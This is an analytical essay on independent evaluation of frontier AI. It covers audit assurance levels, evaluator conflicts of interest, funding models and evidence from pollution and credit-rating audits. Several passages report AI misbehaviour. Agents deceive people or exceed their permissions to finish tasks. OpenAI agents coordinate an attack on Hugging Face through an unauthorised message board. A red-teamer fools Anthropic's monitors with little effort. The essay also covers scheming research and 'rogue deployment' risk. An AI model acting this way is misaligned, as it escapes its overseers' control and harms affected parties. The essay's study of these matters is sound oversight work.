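At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and mostly takes the company's word for everything else. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding soon goes out of date and reveals little about the company as a whole.

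An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests to check that staff ran them as described, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also interviews staff to learn whether they follow the written policies. These checks can expose carelessness or a habit of reporting only favourable results, but the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.

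At AAL-3, auditors stay with a company for years and follow its big decisions as it makes them. They track its computing power to look for training runs it hasn't disclosed. Someone other than the audited company has to pay them.

AAL-4 auditors assume the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams check tamper-evident records, inspect buildings and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level of confidence to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

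AAL-1 is clearly possible today, and outside tests of frontier models often resemble it. Developers can also get parts of AAL-2, but probably not a complete audit at that level. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to internal data, but it covered only the speed of AI development. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and in September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) was still proposing an organisation to accredit them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remain research projects.

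An assurance level describes how much evidence an auditor could get, but not how well the auditor used it. A poor auditor could spend six months at a developer and still miss the main problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The new body could withdraw an auditor's credentials, or give a second team the same access and have it repeat the audit.

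Repeating audits is the most direct test of competence in these proposals. If two teams see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, at least one has made a mistake. But repeating even an AAL-1 audit could cost another $300,000 or more, so an oversight body could repeat only a sample of audits.

A bank can run a cheaper test of its own. It could alter a copy of its loan model to mark down applicants from certain postcodes, give the copy to a prospective auditor and see whether the auditor notices. If the auditor misses the change, the bank has a good reason to hire someone else, though an auditor who finds it could still miss subtler problems.

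### The danger of setting standards too early or too late

According to the roadmap, certifying methods now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues add that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months. Developers may also learn to do well on a required test without making their models safer. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko also describes AI systems as evolving faster than evaluation methods.

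METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a fixed method could mislead buyers. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. If a standard had prescribed one way of counting, every certified evaluator would have reported roughly the same figure. Buyers would probably have trusted that figure because the evaluators agreed, even though they agreed only because they followed the same rule.

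Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. Banks and hospitals are buying AI now, and without a standard they will tend to choose the cheapest supplier or the most famous one. A small firm that does careful work gains nothing from either choice and may not survive until a standard arrives. Loose rules also let a company shop around for an auditor who will approve its product. Developers covered by the Illinois law will have to hire auditors in 2028 even if no one has agreed by then on what makes an auditor competent.

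Standard-setters can treat disclosure rules differently from test methods. Rules on what an evaluator should disclose, such as which version it tested, for how long and with what access, are unlikely to go out of date soon, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already covers much of this. Test methods need more freedom to change. Brundage and colleagues suggest tying each certificate to a particular model version and its safety settings, and downgrading it when something important changes. That would stop a seller from using an old result to vouch for a new model, but a developer that updates its models every month would need many new checks, which would add expense.

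## Can evaluators stay independent of the developers who pay them?

A competent auditor can still go easy on a client. A software company that orders a bias audit of its loan product hopes for good news, and the auditor hopes for another order next year. Frontier evaluators feel the same pull, and they also need the developer's permission to see the model at all. Refusing fees deals with only part of the problem:

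| What gives the developer influence | How it could soften a report | Does refusing fees help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator avoids upsetting the company that pays its staff | Yes |
| Repeat business | It thinks about the next project | Partly; it may still want the next project |
| Control of access | It fears getting fewer models, less time or fewer tokens | No |
| Redaction | It drops or blurs a point to avoid a dispute | No |
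| Other contracts | It could lose a deal worth more than the evaluation | No |
| Personal and career ties | Its staff have friends at the developer or hope to work there | No |

Repeat business can matter more to an evaluator than the current fee. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for a test and will probably order four more at the same price. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing those orders from 10% to 50%, it reduces the evaluator's expected income by $800,000. A flat fee, paid regardless of the findings, doesn't remove that expected loss.

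An evaluator that developers don't pay can still worry about losing access to their models. METR needs unreleased models for the work its donors support, and only a handful of companies have them. Frontier tests often produce ambiguous results, so an evaluator could protect its relationship with a developer without lying, by choosing the interpretation more favorable to the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

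The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest audits comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

In 1996, Gujarat's courts began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. On paper, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

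Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

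1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

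The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The researchers found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

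The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting better firms. Some cheating continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

The new system reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. Capping a few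 very high readings from plants under the old system reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central pool would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and audit as before.

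The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an expert's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and is closer to an AI evaluation than a pollution reading is. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this difference in who paid to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

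While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

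General economic conditions can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout. A more innocent explanation is that issuers share more private information with an agency they hire, and this information sometimes justifies a better rating. But this explanation would have to account for why only the issuers with the most at stake benefited.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

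Frontier evaluators differ from Gujarati pollution auditors and 1970s bond raters, but both studies found that organisations changed their judgements when their incentives changed. An evaluator's good reputation is therefore not enough protection. Gujarat's old safeguards, which included a limit on repeat business and the threat of losing certification, also failed.

Re-checks are harder to carry over from pollution testing to AI evaluation. Laboratories can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but honest evaluators may disagree about what a model can do, for instance because they score a model's cheating differently. A second team could repeat a test on the same version of a model and catch careless or invented results. But if evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with that team, they might all settle on the same poor method.

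Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model's knowledge of biology. It would be foolish to assign that job at random to an evaluator that specialises in testing for deception.

The law also differs, because a Gujarati plant that submitted no audit risked closure, while most frontier developers can still refuse an evaluator. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator punished the worst polluters, so an accurate AI evaluation may achieve much less if nobody acts on it.

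Frontier evaluators have very few potential clients, so losing one is serious. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings in which bundles of mortgages and other debts were the agency's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. These bundles also defaulted unusually often for their ratings.

### Accenture as evaluator, customer and partner

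Accenture's other business with Anthropic may create a larger conflict of interest than its evaluation fees do. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Nine months later, it chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, the firm's consultants might have more trouble selling it.

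Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a commercial interest in a competitor of the company it evaluates.

Rating agencies that sell consulting to the companies they rate offer a close parallel. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used a change in Indian rules that made agencies disclose these payments. Agencies that sold a company consulting rated it an average of 0.3 notches higher than other agencies rated the same company in the same year (a notch is one step on the rating scale). The more the company paid for consulting, the higher its rating tended to be.

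Companies that bought consulting also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so their higher ratings were probably undeserved. The agencies gave these ratings even though they had put consulting into separate subsidiaries. Faculty's position as a specialist business within Accenture therefore does little by itself to protect its independence.

Anthropic defends its choice of Accenture by saying that the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators make its own accountability "more verifiable", and it accepts that direct payment isn't ideal. Accenture's expertise is a good reason to involve it but does little to show that it is independent. The two companies could at least publish what they pay each other for evaluation and for everything else. Companies listed in the United States already disclose audit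 and consulting fees separately.

### METR's ties to the companies it examines

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing developers' money, so its critics focus on personal ties. According to Curi, some object to its staff's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. They also object to METR's ties to developers. A former Anthropic employee recently joined METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

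METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second point fairly answers the charge about that investigation, but METR will have to manage the relationship in future work on OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, so such conflicts will keep arising.

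Evaluators' dependence on developers for access may be a bigger problem than friendships. In October and November 2026 alone, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the results of its attack on OpenAI's monitoring. Every such project needs the developer's consent, and METR has admitted that it considered the value of good relations with developers when deciding which redactions to contest.

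METR's role has also grown. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said its priority was the science of evaluation. Dependence on developers is less of a problem for a research group than for an organisation that the public relies on to check them.

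METR best defends its independence by letting readers see how a developer's involvement affects its work. When Anthropic planned changes to a section of its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with appendices on the review process and the differences between the two reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, and METR commented on the redactions in the public version. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have kept quiet, though readers can't know which other criticisms METR decided not to press.

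### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no reward depends on their findings.
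2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to share where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access, and can speak freely to the developer's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
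4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after publishing them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

The first condition allows developers to pay evaluators, provided the amount doesn't depend on the results. The fourth is harder for a paid evaluator to meet. Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months, so even if its fee is safe from retaliation, Apollo is left wondering whether it will get another contract.

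None of the known agreements clearly meets all five conditions:

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No; large commercial partnership | Mostly; no fees, no veto | Partly; Apollo may also sell tools to developers | Partly; no fee, but a ban on some results |
| Several viewpoints | Mostly; Anthropic uses several evaluators | Mostly; METR has published a disagreement | Mostly; OpenAI chose four organisations | Mostly; same programme as Apollo |
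| Transparency | Unclear | Partly; Anthropic can require redactions | Partly; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions | Partly; no results on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Unclear | Partly; donors pay for METR's work | Unclear | Partly; no fee to lose, and a right of appeal |
| Employees' access | Promised | Close | No | No, as Transluce acknowledges |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to independence. Its weakest point is Anthropic's right to require redactions, and the redactions in METR's October study went further than the agreement allows.

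The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations in general, as an example of good terms, and lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among its early adopters. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is much less impressed. After a first post criticising the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps:

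- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling one.
- It cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.
- It lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret.

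Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with an invented evaluator whose sister runs the AI company he is examining. Halfway through the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. The Forum could close most of the gaps with longer disclosure forms and stricter rules on recusal. But evaluators would still depend on developers for future access, because a standard for evaluators doesn't oblige a developer to invite them back. Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes too far, because the loopholes show only that a developer could influence an evaluator.

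### Other ways to protect independence

Each of the main remedies moves the cost to somebody and creates a new difficulty:

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Developers, through a levy or subscriptions | Big contributors may want control, and volunteers can leave |
| Government payment | Taxpayers | Political pressure on findings |
| Assignment by a neutral body | Whoever funds the body; developers also lose their choice | Poor matches, and a new body that needs supervision |
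| Donor funding | Donors | Donors have their own views and investments, and can stop giving |
| Rotation of evaluators | Developers and evaluators, which start again with each change | Lost knowledge, and too few replacements |
| Cooling-off periods before staff join a developer | Staff, or an evaluator that compensates them | Harder recruitment |
| Liability for careless work | Evaluators and insurers, then clients through higher fees | Timid reports, and small evaluators leaving the market |

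A pooled fund needn't be expensive. If ten developers together needed 80 evaluations a year at $450,000 each, the fund would cost $36 million, or $3.6 million per developer. But the Gujarat researchers warn that central payment does little if the client still picks the auditor. For example, Anthropic could pay into a common fund and keep choosing Accenture as its evaluator.

The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, partly because developers now select the vendors that assess them. The clearinghouse could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk and choose one for each job. Even if only two organisations could test a model's knowledge of biology, the clearinghouse would choose between them instead of the developer.

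Assigning evaluators to developers will probably require a law, because a developer can otherwise refuse to cooperate with an evaluator it dislikes. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the work and its pitfalls. They could require assigned evaluators in those laws before the client-pays model becomes established.

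Changing who pays can replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which people producing ratings for investors skewed their ratings towards what those investors wanted. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. Similarly, a government might want its country's leading AI developer to look safe, while a donor who fears AI might prefer an alarming report. An evaluator with several kinds of funder depends less on any one of them.

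Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same client didn't stop false reports. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Evaluators of frontier developers need that time, since METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying one main question. If Anthropic had to change evaluators every year, each new team would spend much of its time learning how the company works.

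A cooling-off period, such as a one-year ban on joining a developer after evaluating it, would address the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story, but it would also make it harder for METR to recruit researchers. A less restrictive rule would require staff to report any job talks immediately and leave the project.

Making evaluators liable for careless work could undermine their independence by favouring large firms, which tend to have the most other business with developers. If a negligent test contributed to $100 million of damage, a non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay, so it would have to buy expensive insurance or stop testing. Accenture could absorb such a loss much more easily. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen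 if a developer used a favourable report to shift blame onto its evaluator.

A government could also require re-checks like those in Gujarat without changing who pays. Developers would have to keep each version they submit for testing, and a second team, perhaps from AISI, would repeat a random sample of tests without telling the developer or the first evaluator in advance which ones. Re-checks would make it riskier for an evaluator to please a client by skipping tests or misreporting results, but they wouldn't correct a badly chosen method.

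## Does the market pay for research or for repeatable services?

Research produces a new method or finding that other people can use, while a service applies a known method for one client. An evaluator that spends a year learning how to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities, and then publishes the technique, has done research. If it then spends three weeks using the technique on Heron and sends the results to Heron's developer, it has provided a service. It could also turn the technique into a product by building it into software and renting that to banks, in which case each new customer would cost it very little.

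One practical way to distinguish research from a service is by what outsiders can do with the result. Someone who reads a published New York City bias audit learns how one employer's hiring tool performed, but nothing new about how to audit. *METR's June-August 2025 progress report* describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the programmers thought they were working faster. METR calls that figure a snapshot of early 2025, but anyone can repeat the trial with newer tools. It seems very unlikely that an AI company would commission this study.

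A lot of frontier work is both research and service. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, which gave Anthropic a security test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Other developers can also use that finding to decide what their own monitors should read.

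*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is much closer to a service. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it. The public review is useful, but reading a company's report and criticising it isn't a new method.

Knowing who pays doesn't answer this question. METR does this kind of work for developers without charging them, and AISI has paid a private company to invent attacks on AI models.

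### A test that needs twenty sales

A hypothetical evaluator spends £600,000 developing a test of whether models can sabotage software. Running the test for a client costs £50,000 in staff time and computing, and the evaluator charges £80,000. Each sale leaves £30,000 towards the development cost, so the evaluator needs 20 sales to break even.

| What happens | Income after running costs | Result |
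|---|---|---|
| It sells 20 tests at £80,000 | £600,000 | Breaks even |
| The test goes out of date after ten sales | £300,000 | Loses £300,000 |
| A rival copies it after ten sales, and the evaluator sells ten more at £55,000 | £350,000 | Loses £250,000 |
| A donor pays £300,000 towards development, and the test goes out of date after ten sales | £300,000 | Breaks even |

The rival didn't spend £600,000 on development, so it can make a profit at a price of £55,000. The original evaluator has to match that price and then earns only £5,000 per sale. It would need 60 more sales to recover the rest of its development spending.

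The seller could charge £110,000 from the start and break even after ten sales. But a developer that expects a cheap copy next year might wait, or ask its own staff to write something similar.

Twenty sales is also a lot in this market. If ten developers each released two flagship models a year, the evaluator would make twenty sales in a year only if every developer bought the test for every model. If they bought it for a quarter of their models, the evaluator would need four years, and by then the test would probably be useless.

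Clients have a further reason to underpay for a method that everyone can use. Suppose the sabotage test is worth £150,000 to each of the ten developers. Together they gain £1.5 million, far more than the £600,000 it costs to develop. But a single developer that paid the full cost would lose £450,000, while its nine competitors got the test for free. Keeping the test to itself wouldn't make it worth £600,000 to that developer, and the other nine would have to develop their own.

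Governments and donors can pay for things that are worth more to the whole field than to any one client, such as Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. Apollo Research had built its own framework for running tests and used it for tens of thousands of samples. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to abandon that framework and build all its new tests in Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives duplicated effort among evaluators as one reason for the change. Developers that hire Apollo also benefit from the change, without having had to pay for Inspect.

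Philanthropists can also fund research on questions that a client with a release date would rather ignore. Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. Developers can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools, so evaluators struggle to interpret current scores and predict future ones. Solving that problem would help everyone who uses test results, but it wouldn't help a developer release a model next month.

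### What pays for five organisations

METR gets most of its money from donations. It says its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people at the trading firm Jane Street. METR calls independent funding "crucial" for pursuing the most promising research directions. It has an interest in saying so because it seeks donations, but its choice of projects makes the claim believable. These projects include the productivity trial and research on how modelling assumptions change its time-horizon estimates.

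Donors also pay for METR's service-like work. METR says the $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 will fund risk assessments and incident investigations, as well as studies of what AI agents can do on their own. METR's survival is therefore little evidence of whether customers will pay for research. METR may even hurt commercial evaluators, which have to charge for work it does for free.

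Apollo Research has investors, a policy of charging clients market value, and a product called Watcher that monitors AI agents. Investors can fund research before there is anything to sell, but they eventually need a return. A monitoring product can be sold to any company that uses AI agents, whereas only a handful of companies need tests of unreleased frontier models for deception. Revenue from Watcher could fund research that those few developers wouldn't pay for, but if the product does badly, Apollo might have to take researchers off long projects to improve it.

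Transluce is a non-profit that does research and makes Docent, a tool for examining records of what AI agents have done. A tool like this can be both research and a product, because other researchers can use it to find things Transluce never looked for. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its embedded assessment.

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, won three AISI contracts worth about £1.2 million, including one for research on new attacks and defences. It also provides testing services to OpenAI. Irregular has raised venture capital, and investors who hope for rapid growth are unlikely to be satisfied with a few such tests each year, so it has a strong reason to build security products it can sell more widely. It is unclear how much of its income already comes from customers.

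Faculty is backed by Accenture. Faculty's three AISI contracts came to about £1.8 million and included safety research. Anthropic now pays Accenture for embedded evaluation, which Faculty leads. The $1 billion that each company expects to invest could fund a great deal of research or several hundred consultants who repeat the same procedure for each client, and the announcement doesn't specify which.

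The five organisations' known work in 2025 and 2026 looks like this:

| Organisation | Main known income | Research | Services | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small European contract | Productivity trial, time horizons, MirrorCode with Epoch AI | Model evaluations and reviews of risk reports, without fees | Hawk, free software for running evaluations |
| Apollo Research | Investors and clients | Papers on loss of control, joint work with OpenAI on scheming | Tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Watcher |
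| Transluce | Non-profit funding | Methods for understanding models' behaviour | Embedded assessment at OpenAI, without a fee | Docent |
| Irregular | Venture capital; share from clients unclear | Unclear after the AISI contracts of 2024 | Hacking tests for OpenAI | Unclear |
| Faculty | Accenture and its clients | Unclear after the AISI contracts of 2023 and 2024 | Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Unclear |

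Some entries could fit more than one column. For instance, the embedded assessments may produce new methods, but their main purpose is to check one company.

METR lists 14 updates on its website between January and November 5, 2026. Eight evaluated or reviewed a particular company's models, risk reports or monitoring. Two made general points about misbehaving AI agents, one was testimony to the Senate, and three were about METR itself. This rough count understates METR's research, because METR publishes many technical notes elsewhere and the list leaves out its biggest project of the spring.

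That project was the Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also studied private information about how the companies used and monitored their agents. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

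This finding is useful to governments and to developers that did not take part, so it counts as research. METR also says the project demonstrated how to assess a company's risks periodically, instead of testing one model at release. If so, METR has developed a service that it or others can repeat.

At these five organisations, most of the money that clearly supports research comes from donors, governments and investors. Developers contribute access and computing power, and they pay some evaluators for tests. There is much less evidence that they pay outsiders to develop methods that everyone can use.

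### A $400,000 investigation and a $10 million study

Good research on frontier models can cost far more than the hypothetical £600,000. In August 2026, METR reported on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They focused on July 7 to 13 and tried to understand how the agents had used a shared, unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days.

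In an October 2026 post, METR put the cost of API credits, which pay for the use of a developer's models, at about $400,000 for those six days. If all three investigators were there throughout, that is about $22,000 per person per day, excluding salaries. Three people can't read everything that a large group of agents writes, so they presumably needed AI models to do much of the searching and sorting.

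METR estimated that a rigorous two-month study would cost more than $10 million. That is at least 25 times the credits for an investigation about a tenth as long, so the study would evidently involve more than extra weeks of the same work. METR's $71 million in new commitments would pay for about seven such studies if it spent the money on nothing else.

Older evaluations were much cheaper. HELM, a large comparison that Stanford researchers released in 2022, tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts HELM's total computing cost at roughly $100,000, a quarter of what METR used to study one incident.

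Evaluators who look inside a developer's training process have many more models to test. Hugging Face gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 openly available models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 in total. At HELM's average of about $3,300 per model, testing them all would cost around $8 million, though the actual cost would be lower because Pythia's models are small. Frontier models are large, and embedded evaluators want to see their checkpoints too.

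Giving out credits costs a developer less than these figures suggest, because it charges customers more than it pays for chips and electricity. An evaluator without free credits would pay the full price. Brundage and colleagues put their lowest level of audit at $300,000 to $600,000 in total. A developer used to paying that much is unlikely to welcome a $10 million proposal, particularly if its competitors can read the findings for free.

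### What contracts can do for science

The best argument that commercial work supports research is that outsiders can't study some questions without a developer's help. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what a frontier company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. An academic with only public access to a chatbot can't close that gap, even with a large grant.

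In joint research published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied whether training could reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. OpenAI trained versions of its models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting, and Apollo helped test them. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo couldn't have run the experiment alone, because only OpenAI could retrain o3. Other researchers could learn from the published results regardless of any financial agreement between the two organisations.

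Data from real use is just as hard to get. Before METR went inside the four companies for its risk report, it could study cheating in its own tests. It could then add incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A researcher with only test results would have found it much harder to draw that distinction.

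Contracts from several regular clients can also pay for permanent staff, who might otherwise leave when a grant for a single project runs out. Staff can then spend quieter weeks improving the tests. They also learn from regular work where a method fails. METR learned from testing real models how badly cheating could distort its time-horizon estimates.

Developers have supported METR's research for years with free model access and computing power, without paying it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that companies had given it compute credits "to support evaluation research". In 2026, METR still used some of developers' free tokens for research and engineering. Access and computing power may therefore help science more than fees do, at least for an evaluator with generous donors.

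### What contracts can take away from it

Time that researchers spend on client work is time they can't spend developing new methods. Apollo had perhaps 15 to 20 staff at the start of 2026, and its OpenAI pilot needs six people for four months. Unless Apollo has grown since, that's 30% to 40% of its staff. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If all six members of its team at Anthropic come from that group, the project uses nearly a quarter of them.

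Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR as saying that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced". This person says they can't build benchmarks fast enough, respond to every safety claim developers make, or run all the assessments companies and governments request while also developing the science those assessments need. METR doesn't charge developers, so even free services can crowd out research.

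The same people often do research and provide repeatable services. Jurkovic and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's risk report with Hua in October, and were among the 11 contributors to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published a month later. The review was described as lightweight, so it probably didn't delay the larger study much. Doing a full evaluation for every model release could delay such studies, because developers choose the release dates and tend to do so at short notice.

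Confidentiality can turn research into a private service. Suppose an evaluator discovers a new way to detect sabotage but can explain it only by describing how a developer trains its models. If the developer removes that description, the rest of the field can't learn the method. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study have already withheld evidence in this way, though not necessarily a whole method. Other researchers can't easily look for that evidence elsewhere if they don't know what it was.

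Clients also like results they can compare. The developer of Heron wants to know whether version 2 is safer than version 1, and a bank wants to compare three suppliers of loan software. Both need the same test each time. An evaluator that corrects a flaw in its test can no longer compare new results with older ones. It may have to explain to an annoyed client why last year's figure no longer counts, so the easiest way to keep the client is to leave the test unchanged.

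These pressures could shape what evaluators choose to study. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) names three streams of work: capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment. Each was meant to directly inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risks. In monitoring, METR hoped to find scaling laws, regular relationships that would let people predict how well automated monitors work. This is ambitious research that no single client needs. During the following year, METR also attacked the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies could use the results immediately.

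METR had decided to work on monitoring before either exercise, and attacking real monitors could supply data for the more general research, so it would be wrong to conclude that the developers had steered METR away from scaling laws. A better sign of distortion would be evaluators gradually dropping a subject that researchers consider important but developers won't help with.

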